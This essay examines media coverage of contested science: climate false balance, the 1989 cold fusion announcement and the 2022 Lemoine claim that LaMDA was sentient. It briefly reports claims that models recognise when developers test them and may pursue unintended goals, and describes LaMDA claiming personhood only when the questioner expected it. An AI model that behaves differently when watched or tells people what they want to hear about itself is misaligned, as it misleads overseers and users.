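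UC Merced's *Media Creates False Balance on Climate Science, Study Shows* (2019) announced this to the press and quoted the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe, who said that false balance was "alive and well". The numbers are weak evidence for that. The contrarians included politicians and executives, such as Senator James Inhofe and Rex Tillerson, who ran the oil company ExxonMobil. Reporters could hardly cover climate legislation or the oil industry without naming such people. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020), in *Addendum*, confirmed that they had counted names regardless of context, so an article that ridiculed a contrarian counted the same as one that deferred to him. They also wrote that showing only that the contrarians were more visible would be "tautological", because of how they had chosen the groups. Their better argument is that publicity did not match expertise. Other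 researchers had cited the 224 scientists' work 7.6 times as often as that of the 224 contrarians, a far bigger lead than the scientists had in news coverage, even in the mainstream outlets.

In *The Diffusion of a Debate*, the sociologist Rachel Wetts (2019) studied whom newspapers quote on climate change. She took a random sample of 1,768 press releases on the subject that American businesses, campaign groups and government bodies issued between 1985 and 2013. She used plagiarism-detection software to compare them with all 34,948 articles about climate change that *USA Today*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* ran up to 2014. The software flagged matching strings of at least eight words, and she checked each match by hand.

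Wetts found that press releases opposing climate action had a 14.0% chance of coverage, against 7.2% for those supporting it, after adjusting for the issuing organisation's type and resources. Opponents issued 10.4% of the releases but 18.4% of those that newspapers used. The rate was especially low for scientific and technical organisations, with newspapers using only 2.9% of their releases. Wetts found no sign that the opponents' advantage had shrunk since the mid-2000s, and it appeared even in the liberal *New York Times*. CJR's *A tale of three studies on climate coverage* (2020) quotes her conclusion that journalists "continue to provide 'false balance'".

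Fleck's objection applies here too. Wetts classed a release as opposed if it rejected some measure against climate change and did not support another, so a trade association that accepted all of the science but disliked a particular carbon tax would qualify. Novelty could also explain much of the gap. When nine in ten releases favour action or take no side, an organisation that opposes it is more newsworthy. This extremity bias would operate even in a newsroom that did not care about balance.

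### Quoting contrarians in order to dismiss them

Most of the remaining disagreement disappears when one looks at how journalists treat the contrarians they quote. Brüggemann and Engesser examined 936 articles from 2011 and 2012, in 25 news outlets in Germany, India, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, and surveyed 62 of the journalists. They checked how each article treated four claims: that the planet is warming, that humans are the main cause, that this creates serious risks, and that emissions must fall. Only 2% to 4% of articles challenged any given claim, but almost a fifth mentioned or quoted contrarians, more than quoted the IPCC.

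In over 69% of those articles, the journalist also criticised the contrarians, for example by pointing out that they had no expertise in climate science. Brüggemann and Engesser call this "dismissive quotation". One *Guardian* blog post quoted the British politician Peter Lilley after noting that he was one of three members of parliament who had voted against a climate bill that 600 supported. Journalists who doubted the science themselves tended to make the contrarian case in their own voice and quote nobody. One columnist, Christopher Booker of the *Daily Telegraph*, wrote 48% of the 77 British articles that challenged the consensus.

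These figures imply that about 6% of all the articles mentioned contrarians without criticising them (20% multiplied by 31%). McAllister and colleagues studied different newspapers and found a fairly close figure, with balanced or contrarian accounts in 10% of articles. A newspaper can therefore describe the science correctly nine times out of ten and still mention contrarians far more often than their 2% or 3% share of climate researchers would suggest. Petersen and colleagues counted every mention of a contrarian as visibility, while Wetts counted every quotation from a press release, many of which concerned policy. Brüggemann and Engesser's results may make the press look slightly better than it is, because they excluded journalists who had written fewer than two articles on the subject, and regular climate writers probably know more than occasional ones.

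Coverage can also be accurate but inadequate. Lucy McAllister told the podcast Planet: Critical that newspapers now get the science right but, when covering solutions, give more space to people who want to delay action than to relevant experts. This imbalance is harder to prove than false balance about causes, for the reason Fleck gave. Accurate reporting also does little for audiences if outlets run little of it. The Nation, citing the watchdog group Media Matters, reports that the three American broadcast networks together cut their airtime for climate change by 35%.

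### What balance does to readers

Psychologists have run experiments to test whether balanced coverage changes readers' minds, which counting articles cannot show. Dixon and Clarke began a series of these experiments in 2013, on the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Some participants read a newspaper article that gave only the expert view that there is no link, while others read a version that also included claims that there is one. Koehler (2016) reports in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* that those who read the balanced version thought experts were less certain and more divided.

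The participants had only the article to go on, so it was sensible for those who read about two camps of experts to suppose that there were two camps. Koehler therefore designed a harder test, in which all participants saw a table of how many experts on a panel were for, against or neutral. One group saw only the table. The other group also saw one comment from each side, and Koehler told them how he had picked the comments. He used film critics' opinions of well-reviewed and middling films, and then economists' opinions on policy questions.

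The comments added nothing to what the table showed about expert agreement, but participants who read them were worse at telling the issues on which experts agreed from those on which experts were divided. They saw less agreement in general, and even when nearly all experts agreed, they were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that people who read the comments were about a third less likely to think that there was a consensus.

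Koehler suggests several possible reasons. Seeing two opposed experts may make people divide opinion into two camps and assume something closer to an even split. People also find it hard to discount an example that they know somebody chose for being unusual. In an older experiment he cites, participants who had learned that a prison guard was exceptionally cruel still drew conclusions about guards in general after watching an interview with that guard.

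In three experiments, Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian view on climate change lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. Whether the contrarian had relevant expertise made no difference. A statement about the weight of evidence reduced the effect. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp adds that participants seemed less likely to see climate change as something to worry about.

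*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment with 2,167 people. Participants who learned how many climate scientists agree raised their own estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. Those who also read a message disputing the consensus showed no gain, and those who read only the disputing message lowered their estimates by 9 points.

Experiments have had mixed results. Koehler describes one by Corbett and Durfee in which a dissenting expert's comments did not reliably change readers' sense of how certain the science was, but a mention of other studies with opposite results did. Jensen and Hurley gave people pairs of articles that either agreed or conflicted. The conflicting articles made readers less sure about one scientific issue and more sure about another.

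False balance changes people's own opinions less than their impressions of what experts think. In the experiment in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, it reduced perceived consensus more than any of the other attitudes measured. Correct information also has a limited effect. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, people who learned of the consensus changed their beliefs briefly but became no more willing to support policies or donate money.

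Real articles have small effects too. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 climate sceptics read either a newspaper article about climate change or an unrelated one. The climate articles shifted beliefs about urgency by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a typical sceptic from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. An overall index that included policy support and donations moved by only 0.07 standard deviations. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022), a panel experiment with 2,898 people in its last round, found that such gains fade and that sceptical opinion pieces help to undo them.

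So balanced articles probably did leave many readers with a wrong idea of what scientists thought. There is much less evidence that this led to decades of government inaction. But a single exposure in an experiment is a poor stand-in for years of reading newspapers, because repetition matters. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) found that people who accept climate science rated sceptical claims as more likely to be true when they had seen them before. A journalist who quotes a claim in order to reject it also repeats it, and so may make it more believable. The experiments do not settle whether a rebuttal alongside the claim would cancel this effect.

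### Exaggeration at the alarmed end

Maxwell Boykoff's 2013 paper *Public enemy no. 1?* examined how the media represent outlier views on climate change. Koehler cites it as evidence that many television and newspaper reports still included people who denied the problem. Petersen and colleagues cite it in defence of the word "contrarian", which they prefer because it describes someone who opposes the majority position without insulting them.

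These researchers, though, looked for outliers only on the sceptical side. Petersen and colleagues took their contrarians from speakers at a sceptical think tank's conferences, people who wrote a sceptical report, and a database of people who deny or play down global warming. A scientist who expected far worse outcomes than most colleagues would be just as much of an outlier but would not appear on any of these lists.

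The article counts have the same gap. McAllister and colleagues classified articles by what they said about causes, so finding only two that overstated the human contribution to climate change doesn't show that alarmism is rare. A story that wrongly predicted the collapse of civilisation within ten years would have counted as accurate as long as it blamed human emissions.

There are reasons to expect exaggeration of this kind. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, whom Boykoff and Boykoff quote, complained in 2001 that the media confused people by reporting "polarized extreme views", a criticism that applies to both ends of the debate. Wetts found that newspapers were more likely to use press releases that appealed to values, emotions and identity. That category included talk of catastrophe, but also a dozen other themes, such as public health and threatened wildlife, so we can't tell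 from her result whether talk of catastrophe alone made coverage more likely.

Scientists can face a similar temptation. In 2023, just after co-writing a study in *Nature* on warming and wildfires in California, Patrick Brown published an essay in The Free Press called *I Left Out the Full Truth to Get My Climate Change Paper Published*. McKenzie (2026) critically examines that outlet's climate coverage in *Reasonable doubt?* Brown's confession is evidence that the temptation exists, but it doesn't show how many other scientists give in to it. As with the cardiologist stories, a field with thousands of researchers was likely to produce at least one such case.

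### Why researchers could diagnose false balance

We can call an article's balance false only if we know what experts think. On climate change, surveys and reviews of published papers put agreement on human-caused warming at about 97%, and the few dissenters had published less influential work. No such agreement exists about the risk of extinction from AI. Most of the climate measurements came after the period that Boykoff and Boykoff studied, and before then it was less clear which views were outliers. James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told Congress in 1988 that human-caused warming had already begun. In 1990, the IPCC still said that the observed warming might be largely natural. Editors who reported only what a formal consensus supported would have had to leave out Hansen's important warning.

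The dispute also has to be about a fact. Surveys of climate scientists can show that a reporter was wrong to present the cause of warming as unsettled, but not that a reporter was wrong to quote someone who thinks a carbon tax costs too much. Forecasts of how bad the damage will be fall in between, because they concern facts nobody can observe yet, and experts who agree about the cause may still differ widely about the consequences.

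There was also documentary evidence that organised interests were promoting doubt. In 1998 somebody leaked a plan by people from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups, who had met at the American Petroleum Institute. Boykoff and Boykoff recount that the group proposed to recruit sympathetic scientists, train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on influencing the media. It would judge its success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. This is close to the prediction of Shapiro's model that the side with the facts against it will pay for a claim that reporters feel obliged to quote. *No End in Sight?* notes that the tobacco industry had already made this tactic famous.

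The leaked plan helps explain why American reporters kept finding a second side to quote through the 1990s, while the scientific case for a human cause of climate change was getting stronger. But researchers don't need proof of such a campaign to identify false balance. Dixon and Clarke could identify it in coverage of vaccines and autism from the medical evidence alone.

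## What happened when cold fusion was announced at a press conference?

Most physicists made up their minds about cold fusion within six weeks of hearing of it in 1989, because laboratories all over the world could try the experiment themselves. Climate scientists took decades to establish that humans were warming the planet, and people could show that newspapers had misrepresented them only after that. Because physicists decided about cold fusion so quickly, it is easier to see when news coverage claimed more than the evidence supported and when it was slow to report new evidence.

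On 23 March 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton told reporters in Salt Lake City that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, but because the nuclei repel each other, it normally requires temperatures like those inside stars. According to Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask* (1989), the previous 30 years of fusion research had cost perhaps $10 billion and produced no useful energy.

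Pons and Fleischmann had used a glass jar of heavy water, which contains deuterium (a heavier form of hydrogen), with one palladium electrode and one platinum electrode. An electric current split the water, and deuterium soaked into the palladium. They said the device produced about four watts of heat for every watt of electricity, and they attributed most of the heat to a "hitherto unknown nuclear process".

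### Why they announced before publishing

Steven Jones, a physicist at Brigham Young University, forty miles away, was working on something similar. He had detected a few neutrons, barely above the natural background, and no extra heat. Jones learned of the chemists' work in December 1988 and proposed a collaboration, but it never happened. In February the chemists learned that he planned to present his results at a physics conference in May, and asked him to wait. According to Physics Today, the rivals then agreed to mail their papers to *Nature* together from Salt Lake City airport on 24 March. On 23 March, Jones discovered that Pons and Fleischmann had already submitted theirs, and the University of Utah held its press conference the same day.

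Patents were another reason for haste and secrecy. The chemists cited them when they refused to make some details public, according to *Horká historie studené fúze* (Lewenstein, 1996), the Czech translation of a 1992 history of the episode. The university also wanted the announcement. David Goodstein, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), later wrote that the university's administrators had encouraged the two men. He joked that the discovery would have solved the university's money problems along with the world's energy problems.

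The *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* carried the story that morning, before the press conference. That evening, Dan Rather called it "a remarkable breakthrough" on CBS. No scientist outside the rival groups had yet been able to examine a published paper.

### The missing neutrons

Physicists already knew what happens when two deuterium nuclei (D) fuse. There are three possible results, and Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, gives the energy of each in millions of electronvolts (MeV):

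- helium-3 and a neutron, releasing 3.27 MeV
- tritium (the heaviest form of hydrogen) and a proton, releasing 4.03 MeV
- helium-4 and a gamma ray, releasing 23.9 MeV

The first two are about equally common, and the third is about ten million times rarer, so the number of neutrons can be calculated from the heat. Each fusion releases an average of 3.65 MeV, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so one watt requires 1.7 × 10¹² fusions a second. Half of these produce a neutron, giving about 850 billion a second, which would have been dangerous to anyone standing near the jar.

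Pons and Fleischmann reported nothing like that number. Pons told Congress that the heat was about a billion times greater than the fusion products could explain, and concluded that a different nuclear reaction must be responsible. Many physicists concluded that there was no fusion, and that the heat was either chemical or a measurement error. Their reasoning did not depend on replicating the experiment correctly, because the neutrons were missing from Pons and Fleischmann's own results.

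### Five weeks of confirmations

Other scientists rushed to repeat the experiment without knowing exactly what it was. At Caltech, students worked out the size of the cell from a newspaper photograph, using Pons's fingers as a scale. Others studied videotapes of the television news. Physics Today describes a team of nearly 40 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that began each day by "reviewing the rumors".

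Some reporters became part of the research. David Ansley of the *San José Mercury News* faxed a copy of Jones's unpublished paper to scientists at Caltech and Stanford, then called to ask what they thought. He also put their technical questions to a University of Utah vice-president and passed on the answers, which the scientists found inadequate.

The first reports of success came from eastern Europe about ten days after the announcement. On 10 April, chemists at Texas A&M University said they had found excess heat, though they had not looked for fusion products. The same day, a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology said it had found neutrons without measuring heat. Newspapers could report two confirmations, but each was of a different half of the claim. The Georgia group withdrew its result within days because of a basic error. The Texas group retracted more slowly and less clearly,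 after finding problems with its equipment.

On 12 April, 7,000 chemists cheered Pons at a conference in Dallas. Lewenstein lists nine headlines from five newspapers between 13 and 20 April, most of which are about support or funding for cold fusion. By the end of the month, about a dozen laboratories had publicly confirmed some part of the claim, though Pons put the number at more than sixty.

Failed replications took longer to reach the newspapers, because a laboratory that saw nothing had to ask whether it had made a mistake, while one that saw a signal could call a press conference. One physicist described checking a second and a third time and still wondering what he had missed. So even if most laboratories found nothing from the start, the first few weeks of news would be mostly about successes.

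Reporters also had warnings they could have followed up. Critics asked whether Pons and Fleischmann had run the same cell with ordinary water, which should not have produced fusion. Pons said on 4 April that they had not, but about a week later he said they had, and that the result was not what they had expected. When *Nature* asked them to revise their paper, they withdrew it, saying they were too busy. Lindley, then an editor there, recalls that the affair strengthened their belief that the establishment was out to destroy them.

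By 24 April, scientists comparing notes at meetings in the United States had realised that experienced teams were finding nothing. Two days later, Pons, Fleischmann and the university's president asked Congress for money. Many scientists were furious, and some stayed up all night watching recordings of the hearing. Nathan Lewis, a Caltech chemist who had been reluctant to publicise his negative results, decided the next morning to do so.

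The American Physical Society met in Baltimore on 1 and 2 May and heard about 40 papers on cold fusion. Lewis reported no neutrons or gamma rays, and argued that the chemists had inferred their excess heat from doubtful assumptions rather than measuring it directly. His colleague Steven Koonin blamed the affair on the chemists' incompetence and delusion. At a press conference, eight of nine scientists voted against the statement that cold fusion had probably been shown to exist.

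### Did journalists mislead the public?

According to Lewenstein, scientists also relied on newspapers, faxes, phone calls and rumours for the first two months, and were as confused as the press. He therefore rejects the idea that the press garbled a clear scientific view. He argues in *From Fax to Facts* (Lewenstein, 1995) that more communication can go with less stable opinion early in a controversy. In *Cold fusion saga*, he adds that political manoeuvring, competition and news coverage are a normal part of modern science.

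This is a good defence of most reporting in early April, but a weaker one of reporting in the last week of the month, when scientists who talked to one another knew the claim was in trouble and most readers did not. Even *Science*, a journal for researchers, published a mock market index of cold fusion's credibility on 28 April under the headline "Bulls Outpace Bears—for Now!" But the coverage lagged behind what these scientists knew by only about a week.

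After Baltimore, many reporters decided too early that the story was over, and newspaper coverage collapsed. But the first conference to go through the technical questions systematically took place in Santa Fe three weeks later, and the number of scientific papers peaked in midsummer. So readers first heard that cold fusion was close to proven and then that it was dead, while specialists spent most of the year somewhere in between.

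Reporters may also have covered the claim more favourably than they thought it deserved. Dunwoody's *Research On Reporting* describes a study in which Jim Dearing collected 393 articles from 26 American newspapers about cold fusion and two other maverick theories: that HIV does not cause AIDS, and that a major earthquake would strike Missouri in 1990. Most articles were more supportive than critical, but 78% of the 44 journalists who answered Dearing's questionnaire said that the theories and their proponents were not credible. Dearing published the study in 1995, so some of the journalists may have remembered more doubt than they felt at the time.

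Coverage of the unfounded earthquake prediction resembles extremity bias. Five major newspapers ran 68 stories about it, but only eight about a scientifically respectable prediction of the 1989 California earthquake, which caused $6 billion in damage. Science and environment reporters were more critical than their colleagues, but wrote few of the stories.

Jerry Bishop of the *Wall Street Journal*, who covered cold fusion more fully than any other reporter at a national paper, won a prize from the American Institute of Physics. Some physicists protested, and *Beaudette on Jerry Bishop* quotes a speaker who complained while presenting the award that the coverage had not been balanced enough. Critics of climate reporting complained of too much balance, but both groups wanted articles to reflect the evidence, which for cold fusion was mostly negative by May 1989.

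### Where the money went

Utah acted first, committing $5 million on 7 April, 15 days after the announcement and three days before the first widely reported confirmation. Physicists had largely rejected the claim by July, but that month a state council conditionally approved spending $4.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tentative OK for Cold Fusion Funds*. The National Cold Fusion Institute opened in Salt Lake City in August.

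| Sum | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Utah's appropriation for cold fusion | All spent |
| $25 million to $40 million | The university's request to Congress, towards a $100 million institute | Never granted |
| $5 million | A House subcommittee's plan to take money from conventional fusion | The full committee refused |
| About $30 million | A US government panel's estimate of what American laboratories spent looking for cold fusion | Mostly negative results |
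| $30 million over four years | A Japanese ministry's programme on "new hydrogen energy", including cold fusion | Announced in 1993 |

The institute closed on 30 June 1991, after less than two years. Deseret News' *Fusion institute closure ends the hype* reports that the grants the institute expected from industry and federal agencies never came. The university's president, Chase Peterson, secretly gave it $500,000 of university money as an "anonymous" donation and resigned after the scandal. In the institute's last months, patent lawyers' fees took about a third of its remaining budget, according to Deseret News' *Legal fees eat nearly a third of fusion institute's remaining budget*. After the closure, state auditors at the Utah Legislature found that the money was gone and that more was unlikely.

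We can't blame news coverage alone for Utah's decision, because a state university can lobby its legislature without any headlines. The effect on the federal government is easier to trace. During one week in April, cold fusion was on the covers of *Time*, *Newsweek*, *Business Week* and *The Economist*, and President George H. W. Bush asked for a briefing. The chemist Glenn Seaborg briefed him, admitted that he was baffled, and suggested a committee of experts. This is a fairly pure case of agenda-setting, in which the coverage brought cold fusion to the president's attention but the government then asked scientists to judge it.

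The committee, a panel of the Department of Energy's advisory board, published *Cold Fusion Research* (Energy Research Advisory Board, 1989) in November. It found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would become a useful source of energy, or that the reported heat came from a nuclear process. It advised against special funding or research centres, but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments. The government had studied the question for six months and avoided a commitment many times larger than Utah's.

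### Was the verdict too quick?

In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) call the early treatment of cold fusion a landmark failure. They acknowledge that some of them work in the field. They argue that most of the "failed replications" of 1989 were not replications, because nobody had a full description of the original experiment. They also cite a report that Pons and Fleischmann saw heat in only 10% to 20% of their palladium electrodes, while a famous negative experiment at MIT tested one.

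That objection is sound for the MIT result. If 15% of electrodes work, a single test will fail 85% of the time even if the claim is true, so one failure favours the sceptics by less than 1.2 to 1. Twenty independent failures would favour them by about 26 to 1. But if every laboratory lacked the same secret ingredient, the failures were not independent and should count for much less. Repeated failure is therefore weaker evidence than it looked in 1989. The missing neutrons are much stronger evidence against fusion, and in March 1990 *Nature* published a study that found no sign of fusion in Pons's own cells.

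Messinger and colleagues also argue that wrongly dismissing a source of cheap, clean energy would be a disaster, so the panel should have asked for convincing evidence that there was no effect before discouraging research. Such evidence is hard to get, and Norman Ramsey, the panel's co-chair, had threatened to resign unless the report included a preamble that explained why. It said that supporters could dismiss any failed experiment as one that had not worked "for unknown reasons", so nobody could categorically disprove every claim. If supporters may excuse every failure, nobody can meet the standard that Messinger and colleagues propose. Their argument does justify inexpensive further research, which the panel also supported, but not belief in cold fusion or a $100 million institute.

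Cold fusion's defenders are more convincing when they complain about ridicule. In 1990 Lindley asked in *Nature* whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner. In a 1994 essay, Goodstein described a field that had almost no contact with the rest of science, in which outsiders did not listen and insiders rarely criticised one another. These conditions would have made a real effect harder to find, if there had been one.

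Later work did not confirm the original claim. In 2004 the Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to reassess cold fusion. A third were at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions at low energies, and nearly all favoured funding individual, well-designed proposals. Google later spent about $10 million on a programme at several universities, according to *Google funds cold fusion research results still negative*. The researchers began it because they thought the verdict against cold fusion might have been premature, but they reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) that they found no evidence of the effect.

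In *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, Ball considers that a newer paper in *Nature* vindicates that team's hope that hydrogen in palladium would lead to interesting science. In the 2025 experiment, the team fired deuterium ions at palladium, which produces some fusion by a process physicists already understood. Loading the metal with extra deuterium by electrolysis raised the fusion rate by about 15%. The device used far more energy than it released.

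### Which AI claims can outsiders test this quickly?

People remember cold fusion because it failed, so it is weak evidence of how often surprising claims are wrong. High-temperature superconductors, which physicists discovered in 1986, set off a similar race between laboratories and turned out to be real. Cold fusion is more useful for showing what makes a fast test possible. Outsiders could build the apparatus without anyone's permission, and they already agreed on what fusion should produce.

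Some claims about AI are even easier to check. Anyone with access to a publicly available model can test a claim about its behaviour the same day. Outside researchers can partly check Jacob Coxon's statement that models recognise when their developers are testing them, because they can look for this behaviour in released models, though not in models that a company keeps to itself. Blake Lemoine's readers could not test LaMDA themselves in June 2022 because Google had not released it to the public.

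Other witness claims concern events inside a company, and the company holds the evidence. Pons and Fleischmann also withheld details, but students at Caltech worked out missing ones from a photograph, using the fingers in it for scale. Nobody can reconstruct an internal email that way. How long it takes to check such a claim depends on leaks, lawsuits and regulators, and the check may never happen. Other laboratories' failure to reproduce cold fusion counted against it, though less than people thought, whereas a lack of outside confirmation hardly counts against an insider's account of a private meeting.

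Forecasts can sometimes be tested early through their premises. Fleischmann predicted at the press conference that it would be fairly easy to turn the discovery into a technology for producing heat and power. Researchers could test this before anyone built a power station, because it depended on whether fusion was happening in a jar in Utah. Forecasts of human extinction also depend partly on facts that researchers can study now, such as whether today's models pursue goals that their developers did not intend. A negative result could seriously weaken a forecast that relied on such a premise, but even after a positive result, no experiment on today's models can settle how much more capable systems will behave or how governments will respond. Reporters are therefore unlikely to have a meeting like the one in Baltimore, after which they can tell the public that the question is closed.

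Physicists could reject the claim of two respected chemists because they agreed that deuterium fusion should produce neutrons. Claims that an AI has a mind can't be checked this way, because researchers don't agree on what evidence consciousness should produce.

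## What happened when people said publicly that an AI was conscious?

In June 2022 Google suspended Blake Lemoine, who had concluded that LaMDA was sentient, and fired him the next month. In November 2026 Anthropic began selling shares to the public, after telling investors that the possibility of conscious AI was a risk to its business. Between those events, the question moved from one employee's blog to a company's official documents, but the share of Americans who think some existing AI is sentient hardly changed.

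### The engineer and the chatbot

Lemoine had spent most of his seven years at Google working on search and personalisation. During the pandemic he moved to the Responsible AI group, and in autumn 2021 he began testing whether LaMDA would produce hateful or discriminatory language. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) made the case public in the *Washington Post*. Tiku reports that when Lemoine brought up religion, LaMDA's replies turned to its own rights and personhood.

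One exchange especially impressed Lemoine. It concerned Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, a science fiction rule that a robot must protect itself unless that conflicts with obeying or protecting humans. Lemoine said this sounded like slavery. LaMDA's reply was a question about whether a butler is a slave. When Lemoine pointed out that butlers get paid, the next reply was that LaMDA didn't need money because it was an AI. Lemoine took this for self-awareness, but LaMDA's training data presumably included many human arguments about robots.

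Lemoine did not claim to have scientific proof. An ordained priest, he told Tiku that he had decided as a priest that LaMDA was a person, and only then tried to prove it by experiment. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (Shardlow and Przybyła, 2022) quotes a post in which he said that his opinions about LaMDA's sentience came from his religious beliefs and that no scientific framework existed for deciding the question.

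In April 2022 Lemoine shared transcripts with Google executives. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president, and Jen Gennai, who led the company's work on responsible innovation, looked into his claim and rejected it. He also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. On 6 June the company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Just before he lost access to his account, he told a mailing list of 200 people that LaMDA was sentient, but nobody replied. The *Post* published its story five days later.

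Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and told him there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it". The Stanford Daily's *Is Google's AI sentient?* (2022) reports that Google fired Lemoine on 22 July, again over confidentiality, and that the company said it had reviewed LaMDA 11 times. The dismissal is therefore not evidence about LaMDA, and although the reviews might have been, outsiders could not examine them.

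Most researchers did not think they needed to investigate Lemoine's claim that an AI was conscious. Kahn reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus called it "nonsense on stilts" and that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson compared Lemoine to a dog that hears a voice from a gramophone and thinks its master is inside. These critics were relying on common knowledge in the field that language models predict likely words from patterns in human text.

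Shardlow and Przybyła made a more formal argument from integrated information theory, which holds that a system can be conscious only if its parts influence one another so closely that it does not divide into separate modules. In a model like LaMDA, signals pass only from input to output, and each round of processing passes only a single word to the next. According to the theory, neither such a model nor any other program running on ordinary computer hardware can be conscious, however capable it is. The argument therefore applies to every later chatbot, but it depends on a theory that many consciousness researchers do not accept.

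### How the *Washington Post* framed the story

The *Post* gave more weight to Lemoine's critics than to Lemoine, which is fairly close to weight-of-evidence reporting. Its headline attributed the belief to him. Tiku quoted three people against him: Gabriel, the linguist Emily Bender, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, who had once introduced Lemoine to new colleagues as "Google's conscience". She also told readers that most academics and practitioners thought systems like LaMDA only recombined what humans had written, and suggested that Lemoine's religious background might have "predestined" him to believe.

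But Tiku also wrote of a growing "chorus of technologists" who thought AI might soon be conscious. She cited Agüera y Arcas, who had just written in *The Economist* that neural networks were advancing towards consciousness. The article also says that he had rejected Lemoine's claim about LaMDA, but a hurried reader could easily think he supported it.

The story's most useful evidence comes near the end, where Tiku describes visiting Lemoine and asking LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person. LaMDA replied that it did not, and that it was "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine explained that LaMDA was telling her what she wanted to hear, and coached her on how to phrase her questions, after which the conversation flowed. Her first attempt served as a control, like the test with ordinary water that critics wanted from Pons and Fleischmann. If a chatbot claims to be a person when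 the questioner seems to expect it, and denies it otherwise, hearing the claim should not change anyone's mind.

Lemoine's explanation also undermines his own transcript. Early in the conversation, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. Richard Fikes, a computer scientist at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily that LaMDA was like an actor who would take on any persona, and that Lemoine had been drawn in by a persona he had asked for. The comparison explains why LaMDA's words are poor evidence of sentience, but it doesn't show that LaMDA felt nothing, because human actors are conscious whatever role they play.

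Shardlow and Przybyła listed five statements in the *Post* story that they considered explicitly anthropomorphic, meaning that the wording wrongly attributed human abilities to the software. In one, Lemoine "noticed the chatbot talking about its rights and personhood". In another, "the AI was able to change Lemoine's mind". Shardlow and Przybyła prefer to say that a model generates text, because "talking" suggests a speaker who means something.

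One of the two researchers classified the statements on their list, and they admit that the classification was subjective and that neither of them believed LaMDA was sentient. Two of the five statements report what Lemoine himself said, so a reporter can hardly be blamed for those. Journalists also didn't invent this vocabulary, since the same researchers found similar terms in 32 of 81 conference abstracts about language models. But the researchers are right about the sentence on rights and personhood, because Tiku wrote it in her own voice and it makes a disputed interpretation sound like something Lemoine observed.

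The Stanford Daily first reported that Lemoine had hired a lawyer for LaMDA. It then corrected the story to say that Lemoine had invited the lawyer to his house, but LaMDA had retained the lawyer. The corrected version is closer to Lemoine's account, but it makes sense only if a chatbot can hire a lawyer.

### Should the paper have run it?

John Etchemendy, who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, was disappointed that the *Post* published the story, which he called "pure clickbait". He told The Stanford Daily that neither the reporter nor her editors believed Lemoine, and that they ran the story because the words "Google engineer" made a good headline and most readers would not see how absurd the claim was. Techdirt's *Google AI Fracas Shows How The Modern Ad-Based Press Tends To Devalue ...* agreed that the press should not have covered the claim.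 It argued that debunkings such as Marcus's had probably reached a tiny fraction of the audience, and predicted that "for years to come" people would meet party guests who thought Google's AI was sentient.

But the *Post* could not have kept the claim quiet. Lemoine published the transcript on his own blog, and if newspapers had ignored it, people would have come across it without Bender's or Mitchell's comments. His mistake was also news, because Google had asked him to test a chatbot and he had come to believe it was a person. Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, called this "a wake-up call" about how readily people confuse intelligence with consciousness. Mitchell worried about what would happen as more people encountered the same illusion. Even Etchemendy said that the real danger was AI fooling people into thinking it was sentient, which is a reason to report on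 somebody it had apparently fooled. The worry was well founded, since by 2026 about one in three chatbot users had at some point thought that their chatbot might be conscious, according to ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026).

The *Post* was right to run the story, but Etchemendy's complaint about the headline is harder to answer. The headline emphasized the wrong credential, because "Google engineer" implies that Lemoine's technical knowledge led him to his conclusion, and he said he had reached it as a priest.

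Researchers who agreed about LaMDA soon argued about who had misled Lemoine. In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had tweeted that large neural networks may be "slightly conscious". Brundage denied that OpenAI's statements had contributed to the confusion, and Bender mocked him for it. Nobody has shown that Sutskever influenced Lemoine, but Bender had reason to look beyond the press, because one of the best-known scientists in the field had published a mild version of the claim four months before the *Post* story.

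### From an engineer to a company

In October 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI systems probably had little self-awareness and in that sense were not conscious, though he expected that they would be in time. About 15 months later, in early 2025, the broadcaster Andrew Marr asked him on the British radio station LBC whether consciousness had perhaps already arrived inside AI, and he said yes.

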